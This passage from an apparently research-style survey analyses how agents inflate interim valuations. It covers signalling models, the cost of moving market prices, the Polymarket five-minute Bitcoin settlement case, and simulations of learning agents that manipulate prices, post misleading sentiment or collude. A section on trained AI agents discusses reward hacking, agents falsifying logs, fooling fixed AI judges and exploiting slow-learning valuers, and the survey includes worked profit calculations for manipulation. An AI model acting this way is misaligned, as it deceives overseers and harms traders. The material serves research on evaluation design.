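Suppose the company's value has a variance of 3 and the ordinary noise a variance of 2. If investors know x, they give the report a weight of 3/5 = 0.6, as in the simplified example. Now suppose that c = 1 and investors know only that x averages 12 with a variance of 4. The solution is β = 0.5. Inflation still averages 6, but its variance of 1 makes the report noisier, so the weight falls to 3/(3 + 2 + 1) = 0.5. In this model, β is also the share of the uncertainty about the company's value that the report removes, so the report now removes 50% of that uncertainty instead of 60%.

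The prices are right on average but wrong for individual companies. A manager with x = 8 inflates by 4, investors subtract 6, and the price is 1 too low. A manager with x = 16 inflates by 8 and gets a price that is 1 too high. Unlike in Stein's model, some managers succeed in misleading investors, at the expense of managers who care less about the price.

Evidence from executive pay supports the model. In 2006 American companies had to start disclosing more about executive pay, so investors learned more about what managers stood to gain. Share prices then responded more strongly to earnings at the companies most affected by the rule.

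*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that when agents have more to gain from looking good, their actions reveal more about how easily they can game the measure and less about what observers want to know. Valuers who keep adjusting to the latest data rely on it too heavily, according to *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), and would be more accurate if they committed to a weaker response. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces the average squared error of the price from 1.5 to about 1.48.

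This improvement is small and hard to sustain. Once managers inflate less, the reports become more reliable and the best weight rises to about 0.52, so the valuers are tempted to go back on their commitment. A single rater could keep that commitment, but competing investors probably couldn't, because anyone who ignored useful information would lose out to the others. Frankel and Kartik also point out that manipulation doesn't always destroy information. If agents differ only in quality, and better agents can raise their results more easily, valuers can work out each agent's quality exactly.

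The loss of information can be worse in a long relationship. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) studies a principal who watches a noisy performance measure that the agent can secretly manipulate, and who decides when to end the relationship. The relationship often ends just after a spike in expected performance. As both sides become extremely patient, the principal learns nothing useful from the measure.

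### When cuts or restraint carry information

In Stein's model, investors learn nothing from a cut in useful spending, because they expect it from every manager. They can learn something from a cut if managers know more than investors. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, consider a company whose share price has just fallen. Only the manager knows whether the cause is temporary or lasting. Cutting research for a quarter would badly damage a company in lasting trouble but would do less damage to a healthy one. Higher earnings from such a cut can therefore be evidence that the company is healthy, although it still loses some worthwhile research.

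In a June 2026 version of their paper, Aghamolla and colleagues tested this idea using a scandal that began in September 2003. American regulators exposed illegal trading at 25 mutual fund families. Investors withdrew their money, so the funds had to sell shares, which pushed down the prices of companies that had nothing to do with the scandal. Companies in which these funds had larger stakes were 24.9 percentage points more likely to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts while cutting research. The average rate across the whole sample was 11.2%.

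These companies' share prices reacted more favourably to their earnings announcements, even after allowing for how far earnings had beaten forecasts. Over the next three years, their shares also did better than those of matched companies that were more likely to have lasting problems. The reaction to the announcements is better evidence that investors learned something from the earnings than the later returns are, because shares that had fallen through forced selling would probably have recovered anyway. Neither result shows that the cuts made the companies more valuable.

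These findings can be compatible with Edmans's evidence that buybacks and takeovers had worse long-run returns when more of the chief executive's shares were vesting. After the scandal, healthy companies had an unusual reason to prove their health, whereas a vesting date gives an executive a reason to raise the price whatever the company's condition. Aghamolla and colleagues also found that pressure from short-term investors made research cuts more common, and that this effect was stronger at companies hit by the forced selling. A valuer who sees only the cut can't easily tell which motive was behind it.

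A decision not to cut research can also be informative. The companies hit by the forced selling were less likely to cut research when they beat forecasts by a wide margin. A company with very strong earnings doesn't need to cut research to show that it is healthy.

Reputation gives the agent another reason not to inflate its reports. Suppose the agent in the simplified example runs a long series of projects. The valuers trust it until a settlement reveals that it inflated a report, and from then on they always expect inflation of 6. Inflating once gains the agent 0.9 but lowers its payoff from 50 to 48.2 on every later project. Restraint is therefore better if the agent values a payoff from the next project at more than a third of the same payoff today.

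Long projects weaken this effect because the punishment comes years later and an agent on its last project has no reputation to protect. Settlement may also fail to reveal the inflation.

### Short-termism without managers

In the models so far, a manager or agent distorts the work because it gains from a high valuation. *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, shows how short-termism can arise without a manager. The first owners of a company invest in it and then sell it to later owners, who hire workers and collect the profits. The first owners choose the investment that is best for both groups together if the share price always equals expected profits. When the price departs from expected profits even slightly, they generally choose a plan that leaves both groups worse off than some alternative would.

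Hellwig's main example is a market where some traders have private information and others trade at random. The share price overreacts to news, and the first owners rationally invest too much at the start because they hope to sell at an inflated price after good news. After bad news, they may close a good company. If later owners would expect profits of 10 from running it but the market would pay nothing for it, the first owners shut it down and those profits are lost.

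Hellwig's model has no managers, but the first owners gain from a high price because they plan to sell before the profits arrive. Unlike in Stein's model, the market misprices the company even when nobody misleads it. A principal that planned to sell the project or raise money based on its interim valuation could therefore make short-sighted decisions itself, even if it paid its agent purely on outcomes. Hellwig adds that giving the first owners more control over later decisions can raise one company's market value but leave the economy worse off.

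### What carries over to trained AI agents

Stein's argument applies only when an agent gains from a high mark, can secretly raise it, and faces valuers who correct for the manipulation they expect. The first condition holds when a developer uses marks as a training reward. The second may hold less often for AI agents than for managers, because a developer can read an agent's logs. If the developer could see every inflated report, it could subtract the exact amount and the agent would gain nothing by inflating. But agents can also falsify logs, as some of OpenAI's did during the ExploitGym incident.

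*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) points out another advantage developers have, which is that they can inspect the model that scores an AI system, while the exact workings of most measures of human performance can't be observed. The paper uses this to predict, before deployment, which aspects of quality a system will neglect. A developer might calculate the equivalent of the 0.6 in the simplified example in the same way. However, the uncertainty in Fischer and Verrecchia's model is about what the agent wants, and knowing the reward formula doesn't settle what an AI system has learned to pursue. Two checkpoints from the same training run of OpenAI's o3 differed widely in how much their beliefs about the grader changed their behaviour.

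The third condition fails if the valuer is an AI judge that stays fixed during training. Such a judge never learns to expect inflation, so the agent can keep fooling it, as in the second row of the table.

Even if the valuers adjust for manipulation, training may not lead to the equilibrium that economists calculate. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) tested four learning methods, including PPO, a common method for training language models. In the games tested, a sender with private information chooses a signal, and a receiver then chooses an action. All four methods reliably found the equilibrium when it was unique and each player had a single best choice. They mostly failed when the equilibrium required players to randomise. Stein's manager has a single best amount of borrowing, which makes convergence more plausible. But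 the manager chooses from a continuous range of amounts and knows no more about the company's prospects than investors do, so these small games are only a rough guide.

Learning can also continue indefinitely without settling. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a simple learning algorithm that advises a decision maker and is rewarded for decisions higher than the facts justify. They proved that the algorithm never settles at any of the textbook equilibria. In simulations, it kept learning to exaggerate, the decision maker kept reinterpreting its messages, and the meaning of the messages cycled. The messages still stayed informative, and both sides did better than in the best textbook equilibrium.

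Interim valuations are less likely to give such a good result, for two reasons. First, exaggerating did no damage in these simulations, whereas Stein's manager damages the company to exaggerate. Second, the decision maker always knew the algorithm's current strategy. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication would become less informative if the decision maker adapted more slowly than the algorithm, as a valuer might if it had to wait a year for each outcome.

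An agent may be able to exploit valuers who learn slowly. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) gives an example with two states, A and B, and a receiver who judges each signal by its average record. For the first half of the game, the sender uses signal 1 for A and signal 2 for B. The sender then swaps them, and the receiver keeps trusting the old meanings for most of the second half. An agent could do something similar by reporting honestly on small early projects and inflating its reports on a large later one. None of these studies trained a language model on long projects where inflated reports damage the outcome and the valuers learn from each settlement, so it is unknown whether such agents would settle at Stein's equilibrium, cycle or exploit the valuers' trust.

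## How much does it cost to move a market price or a forecast?

An agent can raise a market price by buying, but it overpays for what it buys and loses money when the price falls back. Manipulation is worthwhile if the agent earns a reward from the higher price that is larger than this loss. In experiments, other traders have sometimes corrected a manipulated price within minutes and sometimes left it distorted for weeks. The incentive to manipulate is strongest when a large payment depends on the price at a single known moment.

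### The basic calculation

Suppose an agent's reward depends on the price of a prediction-market contract that pays 100 cents if the agent's project succeeds. The reward rises by w cents for each cent the price rises. Each contract the agent buys raises the price by λ cents, which is the market's *price impact*. After the valuer records the price, the price returns to its original, correct level.

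Buying x contracts raises the mark by λx and earns the agent wλx. The first contract costs about the old price and the last costs λx more, so the agent overpays by λx/2 per contract on average and by λx²/2 in total. Its profit is

wλx − λx²/2.

One more contract adds wλ to the reward and λx to the loss, so the agent stops buying at x = w. The mark is then too high by λw, and the profit is λw²/2. If λ = 0.02 and w = 50, the agent buys 50 contracts and moves the price by 1 point. It earns 50 cents of extra reward and loses 25 cents on the contracts, for a profit of 25 cents.

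In a market ten times as deep, where λ = 0.002, the agent still buys 50 contracts, but it moves the price by only 0.1 points and makes 2.5 cents. Doubling the outside stake w doubles the distortion and quadruples the profit, so a market deep enough for one agent may be far too thin for another with a larger stake. If an agent's reward rises by $1,000 per point, w is 100,000, and the distortion will exceed one point unless moving the price that far takes more than 100,000 contracts. Under the shaping formula, with payments continuing through settlement, w is zero.

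Other traders can reduce the agent's profit by pushing the price back before the valuer records it. If a fraction f of the distortion remains by then, the agent buys fw contracts and its profit is f²λw²/2. With a fifth remaining, the profit in the example falls from 25 cents to 1 cent. An agent that knows when the valuer will record the price should therefore buy at the last moment, before others can respond.

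Some rewards depend on whether the price crosses a threshold, like the extra budget for projects with a mark above 60. Moving the price by d points takes d/λ contracts and costs d²/(2λ) cents. With λ = 0.02, moving it 1 point costs 25 cents, but moving it 5 points costs $6.25. So an agent will mostly try to push the price across the threshold when it is already close.

### Contracts larger than the market that prices them

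Many financial contracts pay out according to a price set in a much smaller market. An agent that holds many of these contracts has a large w. Zhang (2018) showed in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* that the contracts can still safely outgrow the market that prices them if that market is competitive enough.

The reason is a cost that the basic calculation leaves out. A gold dealer who buys gold to push up its price ends up with more gold than the dealer wants, and each extra ounce is worth less to the dealer than the one before. Suppose each extra unit is worth κ points less to the agent than the last. The total loss becomes (λ + κ)x²/2, and the agent buys

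x = w × λ/(λ + κ).

In this simplified version, Zhang calls the fraction λ/(λ + κ) the agent's *capacity share*. It is the slope of the agent's own demand curve divided by the slope of the whole market's. Zhang finds that for each contract an agent holds, it buys an extra fraction of a unit roughly equal to its capacity share. If λ = 0.02 and κ = 0.18, the share is 10%. The agent with w = 50 then buys 5 units instead of 50, moves the price by 0.1 points and makes 2.5 cents. When many similar traders compete, each has a small capacity share and therefore little incentive to manipulate the price.

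Zhang estimated capacity shares from the positions that large traders report to the American regulator. The largest trader's share ranged from about a tenth to about a third across markets. With a share of a tenth, the volume of contracts could be about ten times the volume of the underlying trade before manipulation distorted the price much. Manipulation could be a problem even at similar volumes if the share was a third.

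London's gold auctions, which set a reference price twice a day, came out as fairly robust. If the bidders held contracts on five to ten times the gold sold in the auction, manipulation would add only about 4–15% as much variance as price changes between auctions. The VIX, an index of expected swings in American share prices, did much worse. Its formula uses the prices of some rarely traded options, and Zhang's model predicts that manipulation would add about 22 times as much variance as true changes in volatility. These figures are predictions and do not measure how much manipulation took place. They suggest that a principal who wants to use a market price as a mark should check both how much traders trade and how many independent traders would sell to a manipulator.

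### When other traders correct the price

The manipulator's loss is a profit for the traders on the other side. In a model by Hanson and Oprea (2009), this profit attracts informed traders and gives them a reason to gather more information, so attempted manipulation can make the price more accurate.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) found some support for this optimism in a laboratory market. They gave some traders a reason to want high prices throughout the session, but the other traders counteracted them and prices stayed as accurate as before, according to Comerton-Forde and Putniņš in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*. Camerer (1998) got a similar result in a field experiment by placing large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelling them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

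Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger field experiment and found that distortions can last. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users create their own prediction markets and trade in a currency called mana. At the time, 100 mana cost a dollar, and users could turn their winnings into charitable donations at the same rate. Rasooly and Rozzi bought "yes" shares in a random third of the markets until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another third until it had fallen by 5 points, and left the rest alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

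The effect of the bets was still visible after 60 days. Prices moved back fairly quickly during the first week and more slowly after that. Rasooly and Rozzi had chosen a sample large enough to detect a 3-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups after a week, down from 10 points at the start. Prices reverted much less than expected, so the sample was larger than this test needed. A follow-up experiment on Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

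Their simulations suggest why traders don't fully correct the price. In the basic version, 11 cautious traders hold beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%, each trader adjusts their bet, but nobody wants to risk enough money to undo the whole change, so the price moves back only about 40% of the way. It moves back further if there are more traders or if they agree more closely about the right probability. If the traders take the price as evidence and adopt it as their own belief, it doesn't move back at all.

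The experiment's results fit this explanation. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to manipulate, as were markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could look up an independent estimate. The same reasoning may explain why the laboratory traders did better. In such experiments, the traders know that the asset can have only a few possible values, and between them they hold enough information to work out the right one. Nobody has such information about most real questions, so a buyer who pushes the price up might know something the other traders don't.

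Moving these prices was also very cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, so their sample leans towards thin markets. On Manifold, traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that raises the price by a formula as people buy. In the simulated market, which starts with 1,000 shares of each kind, a manipulator has to buy 201 shares for about 105.5 mana to move the price from 50% to 55%. If 50% was the right probability, those shares are worth 100.5 mana, so the manipulator spends a little over a dollar but expects to lose only about five cents. The formula λx²/2 gives almost exactly the same loss.

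The loss can be even smaller if nobody else trades. The manipulator can then wait until the valuer has recorded the price, sell the shares back to the program along the same price curve, and recover everything except fees. The manipulator loses more than the fees only when another trader takes the other side. If a principal sets up a small internal market to value a project, the agent might therefore be able to move the price almost for free.

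The experiment does not show that bigger distortions would last as long. A price that rises from 50% to 55% still looks plausible, whereas a jump to 90% would probably attract more people to bet against it.

### Closing prices in the laboratory

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš kept much of the design of the 2006 laboratory experiment, but their manipulators needed a high price only for the last trade rather than throughout the session. Many real payments depend on closing prices. For example, in 1998 and 1999, fund managers at RT Capital Management, a Canadian investment company, manipulated closing prices 53 times. This raised the reported value of their portfolio by more than $38 million and increased the fees they collected.

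In each session, 12 business school students traded an asset over 16 periods of 200 seconds. The asset was worth 20, 40 or 80 units with equal probability. Each student started every period with four shares, 200 units of cash and a clue that ruled out one of the wrong values. If the true value was 40, for example, half the students learned that it wasn't 20 and the other half that it wasn't 80, so together they had enough information to work out the value.

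In the main version, a randomly chosen student became the manipulator in half of the periods, and the others knew that this could happen but not when. The manipulator earned

250 + 15 × (closing price − median price).

A closing price 10 units above the period's median therefore earned the manipulator an extra 150 units. In another version, every period had a possible manipulator, who could decide not to trade. If at least eight of the other 11 students guessed that the manipulator had traded, the manipulator had to pay the gain as a penalty instead of receiving it.

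The manipulators made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, so trading became harder or more expensive. Some of the other students tried to profit by trading against them, but not enough to prevent this. Liquidity also fell in periods without a manipulator, because the students knew there might be one. So a principal could end up with a worse market just because traders suspect that the agent is trading in it.

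The manipulators in this experiment could overpay without losing anything, up to the limit of what they had, because their reward did not depend on the cash and shares they held at the end. Their position matches that of a fund manager who trades with clients' money and collects a fee on the reported value. The experiment does not show whether manipulating the closing price would have been profitable for an agent that bears its own trading losses.

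### Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract

In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a real market that created this incentive every five minutes. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price ends a five-minute cycle at or above where it started, and nothing otherwise. A trader who holds the contract can influence the result by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last few seconds. Because the price at the end of the cycle decides the payment, no later settlement corrects the distortion.

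The contract originally settled on a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines Bitcoin prices from many exchanges. Dai and colleagues looked for manipulation on Binance, the largest of these exchanges. Binance's price stayed close to Chainlink's and, about 85% of the time, ended on the same side of the starting price as the official result.

A manipulator has to outweigh only the last few seconds of trading, and does not have to move the price far. In half of all cycles, Bitcoin ended within 0.07% of where it had started. This makes manipulation more plausible than it would seem from the total volumes. In a typical cycle, people traded about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

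Dai and colleagues compared the first eight weeks of the contract with a period in 2025 before Polymarket offered any short-term Bitcoin contracts of this kind. They measured the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each cycle. Relative to the earlier part of the cycle, this imbalance was about 50% larger after the launch. About a tenth of the price change in those ten seconds reversed within the next ten, which had not happened before the launch.

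The pattern was much stronger when the result was still open. In about 6% of cycles, the contract traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The imbalance in the closing seconds was about 3.9 times as large in these cycles as in the others, and about a quarter of the price change reversed. Real news about Bitcoin should have a lasting effect on its price, and it should be no more likely to arrive when a Polymarket contract is undecided.

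To study the results of these trades, Dai and colleagues divided the imbalance in the last ten seconds of each cycle by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in that cycle. They labelled the tenth of cycles with the highest ratios, 1,613 of 16,073, as manipulated. In these cycles the final imbalance was at least 16 times the typical one. Cycles labelled this way were more common at night and on weekends, when there is less trading and the same purchase moves the price further.

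Late trading often changed the result. When the contract gave one side at least a 90% chance and the late trades went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal cycles. If a trader could buy the unlikely side for 5 cents and win a third of the time, the average return would be almost seven times the stake. The comparison doesn't prove intent, because heavy late selling helps the "down" side whatever the reason for it.

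Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the late Bitcoin trades came from dealers protecting themselves after selling the contract. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so the dealer has little risk to protect against, yet late trades reversed the outcome of many such contracts. Second, dealers would be expected to adjust their Bitcoin holdings gradually during the cycle, but the trading came in a burst at the end. The pattern also largely disappeared after August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which is further evidence that the traders had been aiming at the single final reading.

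### Who gained, and how much

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each account, or wallet. They classified a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this test.

| Profit or loss on the contract, first eight weeks | Manipulated cycles | Normal cycles |
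|---|---|---|
| 821 suspected manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| All other traders | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The $8.2 million is probably more than manipulators earned. It measures only their reward on Polymarket from moving the price, before subtracting the cost in trading fees and any losses on the Bitcoin trades.

Selecting wallets by their profits also inflates the figure. Some traders will make $2,000 in these cycles by luck, and the test counts them as manipulators while leaving the unlucky ones among the other traders. Lucky wallets would roughly break even in normal cycles too, so the second column does not rule out luck. The trading patterns on Binance and the changed results are better evidence of manipulation because they don't depend on selecting profitable wallets.

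*Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026), a press report, gave a much smaller figure. It said the manipulation had moved a net total of about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones, and that the $8.2 million was the manipulators' gross gains. SMU, the Singapore university where Yu works, repeated the $1.28 million without explaining the calculation. Heid's explanation does not fit the paper, which puts ordinary traders' net loss in manipulated cycles at $7.6 million. The smaller figure does not appear in the main text of the November 2026 version and may come from an earlier one, so the paper's own figures are safer to use.

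### Why the fifteen-minute contract was different

Polymarket had been running a fifteen-minute version of the contract, with the same settlement rule, since October 2025. It was Polymarket's most heavily traded short-term contract on cryptocurrency prices before the five-minute contract arrived. When the fifteen-minute contract settled, the imbalance in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. Dai and colleagues found no detectable effect on the size of price changes and no reversal.

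Their explanation is that Bitcoin has usually moved further from its starting price after fifteen minutes, so a last-second purchase is less likely to change the result. In their model, each round of trading brings one order. With probability π it comes from a trader who knows the asset's true value, and otherwise it is a random purchase or sale. When the number of rounds n is even, a manipulator can change the result only if purchases and sales have exactly balanced, which happens with probability

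C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of purchases and sales. With π = 0.3, this probability is about 46% after two rounds and 15% after ten, and it goes on falling towards zero.

The model also shows why manipulators don't intervene in every cycle. The dealers who sell Bitcoin learn how often a late purchase comes from a manipulator. The more often it does, the less they raise the price in response, so manipulators earn most by intervening only some of the time.

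This caution makes the price of Bitcoin less accurate. Dealers can't tell a manipulator's late purchase from an informed one, so they respond less to both, much as investors in Fischer and Verrecchia's model give less weight to reports that managers may have inflated. The caution also hurts people who buy the contract without manipulating anything. After an early fall in the price, a genuine late purchase no longer brings it all the way back. In a numerical example from the paper, an ordinary buyer still pays 50 cents for a contract that now has a 47% chance of paying out.

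Hanson and Oprea reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy because informed traders in their model can profit by trading against the manipulator. In the model by Dai and colleagues, the manipulator places the last order before settlement, so nobody has time to correct the price.

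## Do trading agents learn to move prices, and would current benchmarks show it?

Trading agents have learned to manipulate prices in several simulated markets, sometimes when their only reward was the value of their own portfolio. These agents were small algorithms that practised many times. Nobody knows yet whether current language models would also learn to manipulate prices. Live trading benchmarks such as LiveTradeBench can't test this, because the agent's trades don't affect the prices they use.

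The simulations differ in how much help the designers gave the agent. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes two earlier examples. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues (2016) gave an agent ready-made honest and manipulative actions, so their experiment could show only when manipulation is profitable. Mizuta (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful strategies, to search for profit in an artificial market with trend-following traders. It arrived at a *pump-and-dump*, buying to push up a price and then selling to the traders who follow. This shows that a search for profit can find manipulation without a suggestion from the designer.

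### A manipulator with a stake in a benchmark

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, studied a trader whose income depends on an average market price. Their simulated market has one asset, worth about 100,000, and 11 traders who offer to buy or sell one unit at a time. Each trader gets only a noisy reading of the asset's value. When trading ends, the average price of all trades becomes the benchmark. Ten of the traders earn only their trading profit, while the manipulator earns

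trading profit + ψ × benchmark,

where ψ is 40 or −40, depending on the version. No trader can hold more than 10 units, so the manipulator's outside stake is at least four times as large as any position it can build in the market.

The manipulator uses the same simple trading rule as the others, but it can shift the prices it offers by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on its list. In all six versions of the market, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500. With that shift and a positive stake, it bids 1,500 to 2,500 more than it thinks a unit is worth. It recovers a loss of 2,500 on a purchase if the purchase raises the benchmark by 62.5 points, or about 0.06%.

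The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more than that through the benchmark. The other ten traders also gained as a group, because the manipulator traded with them at prices that favoured them, so they had no reason to drive it away. Whoever held the other side of the benchmark contracts lost money. In Hanson and Oprea's model, informed traders arrive and correct the price, but here the number of traders is fixed and all of them follow simple rules.

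This experiment shows that manipulation can be profitable in such a market, though the designers supplied both the motive and the method. A follow-up, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), added manipulation strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions, and found the same pattern of gains and losses.

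### Profit from trading alone

Shearer's manipulator needed an outside stake because it lost money on its trades. A trader can sometimes profit from its own price impact without one, if small trades move the price almost as far as large ones. Tsaknaki and colleagues report that research on real markets has often found this curved relationship between trade size and price impact.

In their simulated market, buying v units in one step raises the price permanently by

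0.0001 × v^0.1,

and selling lowers it by the same formula. With this strong curve, a purchase of 0.1 units moves the price 79% as far as a purchase of 1 unit. The trader also pays a temporary cost of 0.0003 × v per unit, which makes large trades expensive. It has 21 steps and must end with no holdings.

Suppose the trader buys 0.07 units in each of the first 20 steps and sells all 1.4 units in the last step. Each purchase raises the price by about 0.000077, so the 20 purchases raise it by 0.00153. The trader pays an average of 0.00075 above the starting price because it buys most of its units before the price has risen far. After the temporary cost, it sells at 0.00111 above the starting price. Its profit is 0.00036 per unit, or about 0.0005 in total. The sale then pushes the price down, but this doesn't reduce the trader's profit because it has already sold all its units.

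If price impact were linear, the expected profit from any such round trip would be (0.00005 − 0.0003) times the sum of the squared trades. This is always negative, so a round trip can be profitable only because price impact is nonlinear.

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent in this market for 500 practice runs. It saw only the time, its holdings and the price, and it learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the end. They compared it with a trader that knew the form of the price-impact formula, estimated its parameters from sample trades, and calculated the best strategy from those estimates. The table shows average profits in new test runs.

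| Volatility per step | Learning agent, 500 practice runs | Model-based trader, 500 sample orders | Model-based trader, 5,000 sample orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |

At the middle level of volatility, the learning agent made a small but statistically significant profit, while the model-based trader with ten times as much data roughly broke even. At the highest level, the learning agent's profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That level is the most realistic of the three, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's 2018 share price.

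The agent probably kept manipulating prices at high volatility, but random price changes hid the profit. The standard deviation of its profits was about 2.6 times the volatility at all three levels, as one would expect if it traded in much the same way each time. If its true average profit was still 0.0005, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 59,000 test runs, rather than the 1,000 in the experiment. A principal that checked an agent's trading profits for signs of manipulation would face the same difficulty.

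A more serious weakness is the experiment's reward. At each step the agent received the price times the quantity it bought, minus a cost. Buying normally costs a trader money, but this formula rewards it whenever the price is positive. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the price-times-quantity term, the agent sold first instead. Since the agent must end with no holdings, a reward for trading in one direction may be enough to produce a steady build-up and a sudden reversal. The agent still had to find trade sizes that made a profit, but the result is weaker evidence than it first seems that a pure profit motive leads to manipulation.

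*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) trains an agent that is rewarded only for the final return on its portfolio. The agent trades for 2,000 simulated days against 20,000 small investors, who are more likely to buy when the price has risen over the past five days. Price impact grows with the square root of trade size, so a trade four times as large moves the price twice as far. The agent is a neural network, and an evolutionary search repeatedly adjusts its 530 parameters in the directions that give the highest returns.

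The agent settled into a cycle of about 222 days. It bought heavily for about 26 days, then spent about 38 days placing buy and sell orders at the same time, which is known as *wash trading*. It then sold gradually for about 130 days and waited about 28 days before starting again. It made a profit in all 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7% over 2,000 trading days (about eight years), or roughly 4% a year.

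Zhou and colleagues made wash trading one of the agent's possible actions and programmed it to raise the price, so the agent did not invent the technique. The agent also did not need the technique. When they removed the effect of wash trading on the price, the trained agent's average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%, and the cycles continued. In simplified equations for the market, the cycles also continued without demand from small investors, but disappeared when price impact was linear.

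An important limitation of these two markets is that the price follows a fixed formula. Real dealers who noticed the same rise and fall every 222 days would start selling before the peak, and the agent would have to find a new strategy.

### Manipulating what other traders read

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, let a profit-seeking agent influence a market through social media posts as well as trades. Its mark-to-market reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to trade and a number between −1 and 1. The program translated this number into a mood description, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and a small language model wrote a post about the stock in that mood.

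A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, including the agent's, and traded in the direction of the most common mood. Both traders used a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund. Nobody told the agent what its second number did or that it should mislead anyone.

The agent's average profit was about $533 a day when it could trade but not post. It rose 50%, to about $803, when the agent could also post, with gains in seven of the nine stocks and funds. The second trader lost 14% more on average. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to steer the second trader.

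Of these simulations, this is the closest to an agent that influences its valuers through language. The agent was a separate algorithm that learned which mood was profitable, and the language model wrote text in whatever mood it was given.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Daily profits varied by $1,300 to $2,700 for most stocks, and each stock's average comes from only 20 runs. If all the runs were independent, the $270 increase would have a standard error of about $200. Both versions used the same trading days, so the comparison should be somewhat more precise than this. Byrd also measured profits on the same hour of trading the agent had practised on. In an earlier test without posts, the average profit fell to about $20 when the agent traded later in the day.

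The second trader also never learned to distrust the posts. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that can learn, and measuring how much manipulation it takes before that trader ignores the posts. In Stein's terms, this would let the valuers correct for the inflation they expect.

### Collusion without communication

The agents discussed so far acted alone. When several learning agents trade in the same market, they can make its price a worse guide to value even if none of them tries to distort it. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where a few speculators know what an asset is worth. They trade with traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and a dealer who sets the price.

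Each speculator has an incentive to trade heavily on what it knows, but heavy trading moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for everyone. If the speculators all traded cautiously, they would earn more in total, much as companies do when they agree to keep prices high.

The speculators in the experiment used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation. They were rewarded only for trading profit and couldn't communicate. They still learned to trade cautiously and earn more than they would in a competitive market. This made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

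How they did so depended on the amount of random trading. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the speculators learned a *price-trigger strategy*. Each traded cautiously while the price stayed near its usual level for a given value. If the price moved too far, which suggested that someone had traded heavily, they all traded heavily for a while, and everyone's profits fell. The threat of this punishment discouraged each speculator from taking a quick profit.

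With a lot of random trading, the same result came from a flaw in the learning, which let only the errors that favoured caution persist. Suppose heavy trading earns 12 on average, with widely varying results, and cautious trading earns 10. After some bad luck, a speculator may estimate that heavy trading earns only 8. It then stops trading heavily, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. After good luck it may estimate 16, but it keeps trading heavily and the estimate comes back down.

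*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the high profits appeared at low and high levels of random trading but not in between. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the flaw in learning "artificial stupidity".

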